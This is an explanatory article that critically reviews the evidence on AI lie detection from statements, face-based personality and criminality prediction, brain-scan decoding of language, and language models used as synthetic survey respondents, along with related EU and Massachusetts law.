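Quite different methods reach similar accuracy. People who score statements by hand, using a checklist of features such as the amount of detail, achieve about 70%. Interviewers who deliberately make lying harder achieve about 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviewing. Loconte and colleagues infer a ceiling of 70–75%, which they think is unlikely to rise under current research practices. "Ceiling" is a little strong for an average of very different tasks, since many individual classifiers scored well above it, though some of those high scores come from tests that were too easy.

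The weakest point is the ground truth. Researchers could fully verify the statements in only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%), for example because participants described an object or took part in a staged crime. In another 110, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but could not check what they said. A person told to lie may still draw heavily on true memories. In 75 reports, researchers inferred who was lying, sometimes from the impressions of human raters, although people are notoriously bad at detecting lies.

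Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with unverifiable instructed lies than with verifiable ones, so poor checking may make a classifier look more accurate than it is. It was 5.2 points lower where researchers had inferred the truth from plausible evidence, such as a court's decision. For the least reliable labels, the statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, far worse than guessing. Loconte and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the data source, because nearly all of those labels come from material found online. The anomaly is a reason to treat their other adjusted differences as approximate.

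Predicted accuracy also varied with where the statements came from. It was 80.5% for online experiments and 62.0% for experiments conducted in person, and the interval for the in-person figure (45.4% to 75.6%) includes chance. Larger training sets may explain part of the gap. About a quarter of the reports used the same set of hotel reviews, in which the honest reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fake ones. A classifier can do well on this set by learning the difference between how holidaymakers and paid workers write, without learning anything about lying.

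Of the reports, 41.52% were about fake reviews and 63.67% dealt with complete fabrication, whereas people in ordinary life often hide a small lie in a true story. Only 23.96% of the classifiers were tested on an independent dataset. Predicted accuracy was on average 4.7 points lower in those tests than in tests within one dataset, and some earlier studies found that accuracy fell to chance. One such classifier, trained to detect false opinions, failed on false statements of intention. A seller who has tested software only on reviews therefore has little evidence that it works in job interviews.

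### What language models have added

Technical progress has improved lie detection only slightly. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, improved accuracy by 1.5 points over counts of words and grammatical features. Smaller language models such as BERT, which researchers trained further on examples of lies and truths, did 3.5 points better than traditional statistical models, while large language models did 1.2 points worse. But the comparison draws on 12 reports, and researchers mostly just prompted the large models rather than training them further. The literature search also ended in March 2025, so the result can't settle what later models can do.

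Results also vary greatly with the material. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on courtroom recordings, on statements about friends by people told to lie or tell the truth, and on the hotel reviews. The table gives some of its accuracy figures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received a few labelled examples first, while the two video-language models received none.

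| Method | Input | Courtroom | Friends | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | text | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, a smaller language model with further training | text | 76.3% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| Conventional neural network | video | 82.1% | 54.1% | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | video | 52.1% | 50.0% | – |
| Qwen2VL | video | 51.2% | 50.3% | – |

The courtroom scores are less impressive than they look because the dataset's labels came from trial outcomes, with a guilty verdict counted as deception and an acquittal or exoneration as truth. Courts make mistakes, and a transcript may contain other clues to the verdict. The dataset also had only 121 clips. GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance on the statements about friends, where researchers had assigned people to lie and so knew who was lying. The conventional network, trained separately on each collection, scored 82% on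 courtroom video and 54% on the friends, so whatever it found in the courtroom clips doesn't seem to be a general sign of lying.

David Markowitz and Timothy Levine, who study human deception, found that how often a model calls people liars can change with the setting. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends, where it labelled 71.7% of the statements true. On interviews with people suspected of cheating, it labelled more than three-quarters of them liars. In one of the experiments, it correctly identified 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025).

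On interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the researchers used a realistic proportion of liars. Accuracy can fall this low when a judge calls nearly everyone a liar and most of them are honest.

In a follow-up with newer models, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether expert knowledge would help the models detect deception. In each run, the model received a summary of the principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs it also received relevant passages from the theory's main publications. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each judged 700 statements under every condition, making 39,200 judgments in total. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about what people achieve, and the passages made no significant difference.

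Depending on the theory the models were given, their accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements they labelled true ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they had no evidence, rather than more information about the statements. The most successful theory holds that truthful accounts contain more details and complications.

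The average may understate what AI can do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models, stronger ones were already available, and the four received no examples of lies and truths to learn from. But better reasoning cannot recover information that a statement doesn't contain. According to Levine's truth-default theory, the best ways to catch a lie are evidence and confessions, and these tests provided neither. A model with access to university records could fact-check an applicant's claim to have a degree without judging the applicant's honesty.

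### How AI changes an interview

*Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes University of Georgia research that comes closer to real hiring. The research, on one-way video interviews in which applicants record answers to set questions, involved hundreds of online job seekers. Those who knew that AI would evaluate them reported exaggerating considerably more than those who expected a human evaluator, and an analysis of the videos confirmed the difference.

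The scoring software, which Melancon calls "industry-favored" but does not name, rated people who exaggerated their qualifications as highly as people who described the same qualifications honestly. Human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower ratings. The human result fits poorly with decades of research in which people barely beat chance at detecting lies, but inflated qualifications may be easier to notice than lies about one's opinion of a friend.

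The software rated qualities such as teamwork and work style, so the study did not test a lie detector. But it shows that a good interview score is not evidence of honesty, and that a tool can change the behaviour it assesses. Telling applicants what the system looked for was enough to make them behave as authentically as applicants who expected a human to assess them.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them lie about something important. The employer screens them with software that has the pooled accuracy of 74.4% for both liars and honest people. The software flags about 74 of the 100 liars, but also about 230 of the 900 honest applicants (25.6%). Only about 24% of the 305 people flagged are liars. This share is the positive predictive value defined in the previous section.

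The next table repeats the calculation with two of the results for language models. Both rows assume equal accuracy for liars and honest people.

| Accuracy on liars / on honest people | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.4% / 74.4% (pooled classifiers) | 74 | 230 | 24% |
| 54.6% / 54.6% (four language models, 2026) | 55 | 409 | 12% |
| 85.8% / 19.5% (Gemini 1.5 Flash, one experiment) | 86 | 725 | 11% |

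If the employer picked applicants at random, 10% of those picked would be liars. The third row shows how misleading one good number can be. A seller could truthfully advertise that the tool catches 86% of liars, but the tool would have to flag 81% of all applicants to do so.

A flag from the tool in the first row still raises the chance that an applicant lied from 10% to 24%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to just under 4%. That may be enough for a lawyer choosing a follow-up question, the use TruthOrLie's maker describes. But an employer who rejected everyone with a flag would turn away three honest people for every liar. To make half of its flags correct while catching as many liars, the software would have to clear about 92% of honest applicants instead of 74%.

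The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many people lie, which an employer rarely knows. If one applicant in a hundred lies, only 3% of the flags are correct. If exaggeration counts as lying and half the applicants exaggerate, 74% are correct, but mostly because exaggeration is so common. Terrorists are so rare among travellers that nearly every alarm from a tool this accurate would be false.

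Loconte and colleagues still consider computer models the best available way to judge statements at scale, because unaided people do so much worse. They also cite experiments in which people made an accurate classifier's results worse when allowed to intervene. This is a fair argument against trusting an interviewer's hunch, but an employer can check references and test skills instead of relying on either a hunch or a model.

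### Reading character from a face

Physiognomy is inferring a person's character from outward appearance, especially the face. It is thousands of years old. In the nineteenth century, the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso claimed that born criminals could be recognised by their features. Physiognomy also helped justify slavery and Nazi racial policy. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) argue that machine learning has brought physiognomy back with a new claim to objectivity. They cite one product, marketed to defence contractors, whose maker says it can predict "pedophilia", "terrorism" and "bingo playing".

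The studies behind this revival often report high accuracy. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that software they had trained on ID photographs of Chinese men recognised those labelled "criminal" 89.51% of the time. They had fewer than 2,000 photographs and published three of each kind. Andrews and colleagues point out that the supposed criminals in these examples wore dark T-shirts and looked older and glum, while the other men smiled and wore white collars and suit jackets. Clothing and grooming reflect income, and poorer people are more likely to be arrested and convicted.

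In a 2020 study, Kabir and colleagues claimed 89.5% accuracy at sorting web images into normal, autistic, drug-addicted and criminal people. Andrews and colleagues think the images probably came from typing those words into a search engine, which returns mostly mugshots for "criminal". The published examples of autistic people all appeared to have chromosomal disorders, which, unlike autism, are visible in the face.

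In a 2018 study, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women in telling gay from heterosexual people from their profile photographs. They took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb shape both the face and sexual orientation. Other researchers traced the result to glasses, make-up, facial hair and, above all, head tilt and camera angle.

Kosinski tried to remove such differences in a 2024 study of political views, in which participants posed with neutral expressions and their chins at a right angle to the body. The predictions then correlated only 0.22 with people's politics, explaining about 5% of the variation. Even this may partly reflect posture, because the parts of the face that mattered most, such as the nostrils and the edge of the jaw, are those that change most in a photograph when someone tips their head forward. Andrews and colleagues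 half-jokingly suggest using a bite bar to hold the jaw still.

Small samples allow another error. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* gives the example of a researcher who tests 18 personality factors on two small sets of photographs. A couple of them will seem to work by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

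1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%.

Some studies have tiny samples. Andrews and colleagues also discuss an experiment in detecting lies from faces and pulse that achieved its high accuracy with four participants.

The McGill article also includes a quick test of reliability. Its author photographed himself with a neutral expression, and an app that reads character from faces classified him as a "bear" with a choleric-melancholic temperament. When he took a second picture in the same clothes and light, but smiling, the app classified him as a sanguine-phlegmatic "horse".

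Andrews and colleagues accept that these classifiers are often accurate on photographs from the same source and find real patterns. They convincingly dispute what the patterns mean, because no accuracy score can show that criminality or sexual orientation has a biological cause visible in the face. They go too far when they write that it is impossible to control for overfitting, a model's tendency to memorise accidents of its training data, with fewer than 2,000 images. Testing on separate photographs can reveal overfitting, though it can't reveal an irrelevant difference that runs through all the photographs, such as everyone in one group wearing the same T-shirt.

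They also demand biological evidence of a mechanism. A claim about causes needs that evidence, but a forecast may not. For example, an employer could want to know only whether a face predicts success at work, whatever the reason.

### The "Photo Big Five"

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), the finance researchers Guenzel, Kogan and two colleagues used an algorithm to score the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 graduates of American business schools on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The algorithm's creators had trained it on photographs of people who also filled in a personality questionnaire. It is an updated version of one by Kachur and colleagues, whose research is among the work that Andrews and colleagues criticise.

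Guenzel and colleagues found that the scores predicted the rank of a graduate's business school and pay in the first job afterwards. Men whose faces scored in the most "desirable" fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8%. Adjusting for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph shrank the gaps to 4.3% and 4.7%. For comparison, the pay gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women.

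With so many people, the result is unlikely to be luck, but it is much less clear that the scores measure personality. Their correlations with the questionnaire ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, so the photograph accounts for 2% to 13% of the variation in people's answers. The researchers call this comparable to ratings by colleagues, whose correlations range from 0.30 to 0.41, but most of the algorithm's correlations are lower.

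"Desirable" also has an unusual meaning here. The researchers multiplied each graduate's five scores by the weights that best fitted the outcome in the same data, so the most desirable face is the one whose scores went with the highest pay. The pay figures were themselves estimates, which the data company Revelio Labs made from employer, job, industry, location and seniority.

The adjustments for the photograph cover blur, glasses, smiling, retouching and apparent age, but not the angle of the head, which caused major problems in the earlier studies. A more serious alternative explanation is that employers favour certain faces. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that the way others react to a face may influence personality. But if employers pay some people more because of their faces, the score will predict pay even if it does not measure personality. A company that then hired by the score would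 repeat the favouritism and could cite the better-than-chance forecast to justify it.

Gizmodo and others criticised the paper, with Gizmodo noting that investigations had found commercial personality tools extremely unreliable. The researchers reply in Knowledge at Wharton, their business school's publication, that nobody should take the study as support for using such scores in employment decisions. They present it as a warning about a technology that companies are already adopting, and Guenzel stresses that people cannot easily change their faces.

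The defence is reasonable as a description of the later work, but the March 2025 abstract called the measure "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", which was an overclaim. The same abstract warned of discrimination. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) removed the phrase about hiring from the abstract of a later version, which still warns of discrimination.

### Newer models that read images

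The face studies described so far used specialised software, but many language models now accept images, so anybody can upload a face and ask about it. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tried this with 150 AI-generated faces and two image models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT-image-1-mini. Both models consistently refused to say whether the person in a picture was gay or straight. When shown two faces and asked who was more likely to be gay, they refused more than 90% of the time.

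A refusal doesn't show how accurate an answer would have been, but the rest of the experiment illustrates how a classifier can be accurate without detecting anyone's sexual orientation. Datta and colleagues asked the same models to edit 1,002 artificial faces so that the person looked gay or straight, and Hispanic, Black, white or Asian. Gemini almost always complied, and the OpenAI model refused between 17% and 30% of the requests, depending on the source of the faces. The researchers then trained ordinary image classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones, and the classifiers were 83% to 88% accurate. When both sets of pictures were made with the same instruction, accuracy stayed near 50%.

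The people in these pictures don't exist, so they have no sexual orientation. The classifiers had learned the image models' stereotypes, yet they scored higher than Wang and Kosinski's software. High accuracy shows that two sets of pictures differ, but finding out why requires other evidence.

Some developers have the more defensible goal of predicting *apparent* personality, the first impression a face makes on others. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents a system that guesses a person's apparent type on the Myers-Briggs scale, a popular personality test, so that a robot can adapt its behaviour when it meets them. People's impressions are a valid ground truth for this prediction, even if the impressions are wrong. The output would be misleading if an employer read it as the person's actual character.

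### How the two kinds of evidence compare

Research on words has plenty of confounds too, as the hotel reviews show. But classifiers also beat chance on statements that researchers could verify, and on average they lost only a few points of accuracy on a new dataset. Hand-scoring methods based on theories of lying are about as accurate. A plausible explanation is that liars have to invent details and may avoid any that somebody could check. This evidence supports a real but limited signal, which can disappear when the topic or language changes.

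The face studies have not excluded simpler explanations such as clothing, posture, camera angle and the prejudices of the people who supplied the labels. In a better test, researchers would photograph everyone under identical conditions with the head fixed, state one hypothesis in advance, and check the result on people from a different place. The 2024 study of political views met some of these conditions and found a weak correlation, which the tilt of people's heads may explain.

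The charge of pseudoscience fits some of this work much better than the rest. Verbal lie detection is ordinary science with mediocre results, and a company that quotes 70% accuracy without evidence from the setting where it sells the tool is overclaiming. Wu and Zhang's work on criminal faces comes much closer to pseudoscience. They said they had strong evidence that software can infer criminality from a face. When critics objected, Wu and Zhang accused people who thought the method might work in practice of ignoring the base rate.

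### Which uses are illegal

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions from biometric data such as the face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It adds that workers and students have little power to object and could suffer discrimination.

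Article 5 also prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The preamble bases this ban on the presumption of innocence, under which authorities must judge people by what they have done. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Another ban covers software that uses biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. A product based on either of Kosinski's studies would probably violate this ban. The preamble justifies the bans in general by citing human dignity, equality, privacy and other fundamental rights.

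None of these bans mentions lie detection as such. A tool that infers a candidate's emotions from their face to judge honesty may well be illegal, but one that analyses only a transcript falls outside the emotion ban, because written words are not biometric data. The Act classes polygraphs and similar tools for police and border authorities as high-risk, along with software that evaluates job candidates, and permits them under conditions such as risk management and human oversight. Scoring an applicant's conscientiousness from a photograph isn't clearly prohibited either, since personality is neither an emotion nor on the list of protected characteristics.

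A much older and simpler rule in Massachusetts bans lie detector tests in employment. Its definition includes any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" that purports to help detect deception. The law firm Venable (2024) thinks courts may apply this to automated interviews. The definition depends on a test's purpose, not its method or accuracy, so it could cover tests that analyse transcripts or faces, even if they are accurate.

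## Decoding thoughts from brain scans

Unlike a transcript or a photograph, a brain scan gives software a measurement of the brain itself. Reading minds by connecting a language model to a scanner was one of the proposals that Bjarnason compared with the services of psychics. Two months before his essay appeared, Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth at the University of Texas at Austin described such a system in *Nature Neuroscience*. It turned scans into running text, and their work stands up to scrutiny much better than Bjarnason's comparison suggests.

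### How the Texas decoder works

The group used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen in the brain. These changes lag behind the activity of brain cells. Freeman (2023), in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*, explains that the signal rises and falls over about ten seconds, so more than 20 words can affect a single image. Software therefore can't look up the word that belongs to each image. The researchers worked in the opposite direction and predicted the scan from the words:

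1. Three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in the scanner.
2. A language model converted the words of the stories into numbers that represent their meaning. Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers Use AI to Decode Words From Brain Scans* identifies it as GPT-1, an early forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. For each person, the researchers then fitted an encoding model, which uses these numbers to predict activity across that person's brain.
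3. The person heard a new story. The language model proposed words that could plausibly come next, and the encoding model predicted the scan that each candidate sequence would produce.
4. The software kept the sequences whose predicted scans best matched the real one, extended them with more words, and repeated the comparison. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) calls this a beam search.

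The logic is that of Bayes' rule:

P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words)

The encoding model supplies the first factor on the right and the language model supplies the second. If the scan contained no information, P(scan | words) would be about the same for every sequence, and the software would return whatever text had the highest probability under the language model. That text would still be fluent, so fluent output is not evidence that a decoder works.

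### What it recovered

The decoder usually produced a paraphrase. In an example from UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the output was "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." According to the university, the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time.

Different measures give very different impressions of this performance. Word error rate is the number of words someone would have to replace, insert or delete to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the original. Matuschak (2023) records a rate of 92–94% for the decoder, which would be dismal for a dictation program. But he rightly calls the measure misleading here, because it counts paraphrases as errors. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*,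 scored similarity of meaning instead. A decoder they trained on ten hours of a person's own scans scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance on a new story. A result that far from chance can't be luck, but it doesn't show how much of the story a reader could follow.

The 2023 study also tested the decoder on imagined speech and silent films. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), participants imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output. A random guess would be right one time in five, so this is a much easier test than transcribing an unknown thought. Participants also watched short silent films, and the output matched descriptions of the films for visually impaired people significantly better than chance would explain.

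The researchers also ran two tests concerning privacy. When they applied one person's decoder to another person's scans, the results were unintelligible. Participants could also defeat their own decoder while the recording played by naming and imagining animals or by silently telling a different story.

These tests are also good evidence that the language model was not inventing the text. Every test used the same language model, but the output followed the story only when the scans came from the right person and that person was paying attention to it.

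### When noise scored as well as brain signals

Other researchers had reported success with electroencephalography (EEG), which records faint electrical currents through sensors on the scalp. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated a leading method, training and testing models on EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They then added a control that earlier studies had left out, training and testing the same models on random numbers.

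They also examined teacher forcing, in which the software replaces each word the language model writes with the correct one before the model predicts the next. This is a normal way to train a model, but in a test it reveals most of the answer, and nobody would have the correct words when decoding a patient's thoughts. The table shows BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence.

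| Language model | Teacher forcing in the test | Brain signals | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | yes | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| BART | no | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus | yes | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| Pegasus | no | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | yes | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| T5 | no | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Without teacher forcing, the model that received the EEG of someone reading a lukewarm film review generated "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946," and the model that received noise generated text about a man's degree from the University of Virginia. With teacher forcing, both models generated the same garbled sentence about a film.

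The published scores therefore measured the language model and the correct words it received, rather than anything in the EEG. The results were overstated, but there is no sign of fraud. The paper on DeWave, another system for turning EEG into text, openly stated that its test used teacher forcing, and its lead author, Yiqun Duan, also co-wrote the critique.

Jo and colleagues' findings leave open the possibility that EEG contains some trace of language. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, ran eight models on the same collection of recordings and again found no statistical difference between results from EEG and from noise. They then recorded two people reading sentences and silently repeating them over eight days, with some sentences used 16 times. This time they measured how well numbers computed from the EEG correlated with numbers representing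 the sentence, rather than having the models produce text. The best model reached a correlation of 0.17 when given EEG and 0.07 when given noise.

That suggests a real but weak signal. The improvement depended on recording the same sentences repeatedly, and adding sentences from outside the test set did not help. The models may therefore have been recognising familiar sentences rather than decoding new ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that matching the quality of machine translation would take about 700 repetitions of every sentence.

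### A leak that simple noise would miss

d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, presented a decoder that they had tested on 723 people reading or listening. They used EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which a helmet-like scanner detects the brain's tiny magnetic fields. Their software took three seconds of signal from the start of each word and processed all the words of a sentence together.

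Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) noticed in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that these three-second windows overlap. By matching the shared parts, a neural network can work out when the next word began, and so roughly how long each word lasted. Duration helps identify the word, because "the" takes much less time to say than "hospital", but this is a form of data leakage that has nothing to do with the brain.

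To measure the effect, Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced one listener's MEG with an artificial signal that had the same overlaps. The decoder identified the fifty most common words with 22.0% accuracy, compared with 22.3% on the real recordings. When they generated separate noise for each word, which removed the overlaps, accuracy fell to 5.8%. A researcher who had tried only separate noise would have wrongly concluded that most of the 22.3% came from the brain, so a control has to preserve everything about the data except the brain activity.

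The fix was to decode each word separately, then use a language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose among the plausible sentences. Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this on 100 short sentences that a patient might need, such as requests for water. They assembled the sentences from one listener's responses to individual words, with five recordings of each word. The comparison separates the brain's contribution from the language model's.

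| What the system used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain signals alone | 74.3% |
| Language model and noise | 97.1% |
| Language model and brain responses shuffled among the words | 88.3% |
| Language model and the right brain responses | 36.6% |

Neither the evidence from the brain nor the language model was much use alone, but together they halved the errors. When the researchers gave the language model four times as much weight, the error rate rose to 59.7%, because the plausibility of a sentence began to outweigh the evidence from the brain.

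The task was still far easier than reading someone's thoughts. The vocabulary had only 92 words, the software was told when each word started and how many words each sentence had, and the person had heard the words rather than thought of them. Even so, the software got only 26% of the sentences entirely right. But the method's history is a good argument against calling the field pseudoscience, because researchers found a serious fault in an influential result, published the control that exposed it, and thanked Stéphane d'Ascoli for checking a draft.

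### Transfer, captions, typing and implants

The Texas decoder originally needed 16 hours of scans from each user. Tang and Huth reduced this by reusing other people's decoders. The new user hears stories or watches silent films that the others have heard or watched in the scanner. They train software to convert the new user's brain activity into the pattern the others would show, and then apply the others' decoders. After 70 minutes of such recordings, the output scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance if the user had heard stories and 8.3 if they had watched films.

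Training the newer version takes about an hour, according to *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025). Aphasia is a loss of language, often after a stroke, and people who have it may not understand 16 hours of stories. Being able to train the decoder with silent films is therefore an advance for them.

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) decoded what people saw rather than what they heard. Six people watched short videos during fMRI, and Horikawa trained linear models to predict the meaning of each video's captions from the scans. To describe a new video, the method started with a meaningless placeholder. A language model repeatedly suggested changes, and software kept those that brought the text's meaning closer to what the linear models had predicted from the scan. The finished description identified the right video among 100 candidates about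 half the time, compared with 1% by guessing. When people recalled a video from memory, the figure was nearly 40% for the best participants.

Horikawa also tested whether the language model had imposed the structure of the sentences. When he trained the linear models on captions with scrambled word order, the method produced relevant words in an incoherent order, so the language model could not create a sensible sentence by itself. This result doesn't exclude a subtler bias towards common scenes, since the experiment included no videos of unlikely events, such as a man biting a dog. Horikawa describes the output as an interpretation rather than a pure readout of the brain.

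*Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain2Qwerty, a system from researchers at Meta that decodes what people type from MEG or EEG recordings of their brains. The researchers recorded 35 volunteers as they typed short Spanish sentences they had memorised. The system got 29% of characters wrong on average with MEG and 65% with EEG. With MEG, the error rate ranged from 18% for the best participant to 47% for the worst. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgically implanted chips*, reports that the screen showed no letters during typing, which kept eye movements from contaminating the signals. Jayalath and Parker Jones also ran their timing control on this system and found that timing explained little of its performance.

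A second version appeared in June 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives an average word error rate of 39% for nine healthy volunteers, and 22% for the best volunteer. *Text Without Typing* reports that the system was trained on 90 hours of recordings and that a language model, Qwen3-4B, corrects the decoded words as a final step.

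The preprint *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) reports that the language model's corrections in the first version sometimes fixed the volunteers' own typing mistakes, so the output no longer matched what they had typed. This is useful in a communication aid but would be a fault in a record of someone's thoughts. The system also learns from typing, which its intended users cannot do, as The Next Web (2026) points out.

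Surgical implants have gone furthest in helping people who are paralysed. Dolan describes a 2021 study in which a man with paralysed hands imagined he was writing, and software decoded the attempted movements at 90 characters per minute with 94% accuracy. Another 2021 study, which Jayalath and Parker Jones use for comparison, decoded a paralysed person's attempted speech from a 50-word vocabulary, with a median word error rate of 25.6%. Implants require opening the skull, which risks bleeding and infection. Like the typing system, they mainly pick up deliberate attempts to move, so they are better described as replacing a hand or voice than as reading private thoughts.

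### Interrogation, lie detection and monitoring at work

None of these experiments tested interrogation, lie detection or the monitoring of employees. The participants were willing, and the researchers knew what each person was hearing, watching, recalling or typing, so they could check the output. A company that cited this research to sell a brain scanner to the police would be overclaiming, even if the research is sound.

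To show that a decoder works for interrogation, researchers would have to test it on people who had something to hide and refused to help with training, then compare the output with independently verified facts. The evidence so far suggests it would fail, since volunteers could defeat the Texas decoder by thinking about animals. Tang has warned that this could change as the technology improves.

The decoder would also have to preserve details that it currently loses. In the example about the driver's licence, "I" became "she". In another, "didn't know whether to scream, cry or run away" became "started to scream and cry". A listener would still get the gist, but the meaning of a confession can depend on who did something and whether they did it or only thought about it.

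Lie detection has a more basic problem, because decoding the content of a thought does not reveal whether the person believes it. The Texas decoder worked on stories people heard and on stories they imagined telling. So if an innocent suspect pictured a crime while a detective described it, a decoder might produce a description of the crime. A useful study would need verified lies and truths from people with something at stake. The decoder would also have to beat software that judges honesty from words alone. Such software is right about three times in four when half the statements are lies.

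Monitoring at work would require portable equipment. fMRI is confined to the laboratory, and MEG is so sensitive to metal that the Meta team needed a keyboard with silver springs. EEG caps are portable, but they gave the 65% character error rate even with cooperative typists. Huth's group has proposed functional near-infrared spectroscopy, a portable method that measures blood flow at lower resolution than fMRI. When they simulated it by blurring fMRI scans, the decoding got worse but did not fail completely. An employer might want to measure only tiredness or attention, but claims to do so would need separate evidence from claims to decode words.

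In 2023 an outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought there was "likely a very long way to go" before anyone need worry about scanners detecting thoughts. The expert noted that the decoder needed 16 hours of training, but it now needs only about one hour. Andorno and Lavazza (2023), in *How to deal with mind-reading technologies*, treat mental privacy as a human rights issue. Tang and Huth raise a more immediate problem with consent. Someone who agrees to watch silent films in a scanner may not realise that the recordings could help a decoder turn their later brain activity into words.

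## Replacing survey respondents with language models

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a described person would, so no human has to take part. Companies and researchers also call the practice "silicon sampling", and they use the term "digital twin" when the description is of one real individual. Critics have called the practice "snake oil" and its findings "made up", although it does better on some questions than those words suggest.

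### How to make a synthetic respondent

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. A researcher writes profiles, for example of a 58-year-old Hispanic man in Arizona who left school at 18 and leans Republican. Together the profiles should match the population, so the researcher usually draws them from census tables or the records of an earlier survey.
2. A prompt tells the model to answer as that person and gives it a question with its answer options.
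3. The model produces an answer, and the same profile may answer differently next time.
4. Software repeats this for every profile and adds up the answers, giving more weight to groups with too few profiles.

Instead of taking one answer in step 3, the researcher can read off the probability that the model gives to each option. If profile *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights sum to 1, the estimated share of the public choosing answer *a* is

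share(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × P(*a* | profile *i*).

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that, in models trained to follow instructions, the probabilities of the first token often don't match the answer the model then writes. Further training on real survey data brings the predicted answers closer to those of human groups.

Small choices can greatly change the result. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that changing only the order of the facts a model was given about each respondent could move the overall result by double digits.

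### The case for asking a model

Lisa Argyle and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea in 2023. They gave a language model descriptions of thousands of people from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it predict how each had voted between 2012 and 2020. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the predictions matched people's votes 90% of the time. But most American partisans vote for their own party, so anyone who knows a voter's party can guess the vote nearly as well without a language model.

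Replacing survey respondents with language models is attractive because it is cheaper and faster. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, by a machine-learning researcher and published by AM 920 The Answer, cites a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Surveys are expensive partly because few people now respond. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) drew on a panel of randomly selected adults, and 87% of the members it approached took the survey. The response rate falls to 3% when it includes everybody who refused to join the panel or later dropped out. A pollster has to assume that, after weighting, the 3% think like the other 97%. This assumption has held up better than one might expect, and Dimock (2026) argues in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that polls have not got worse.

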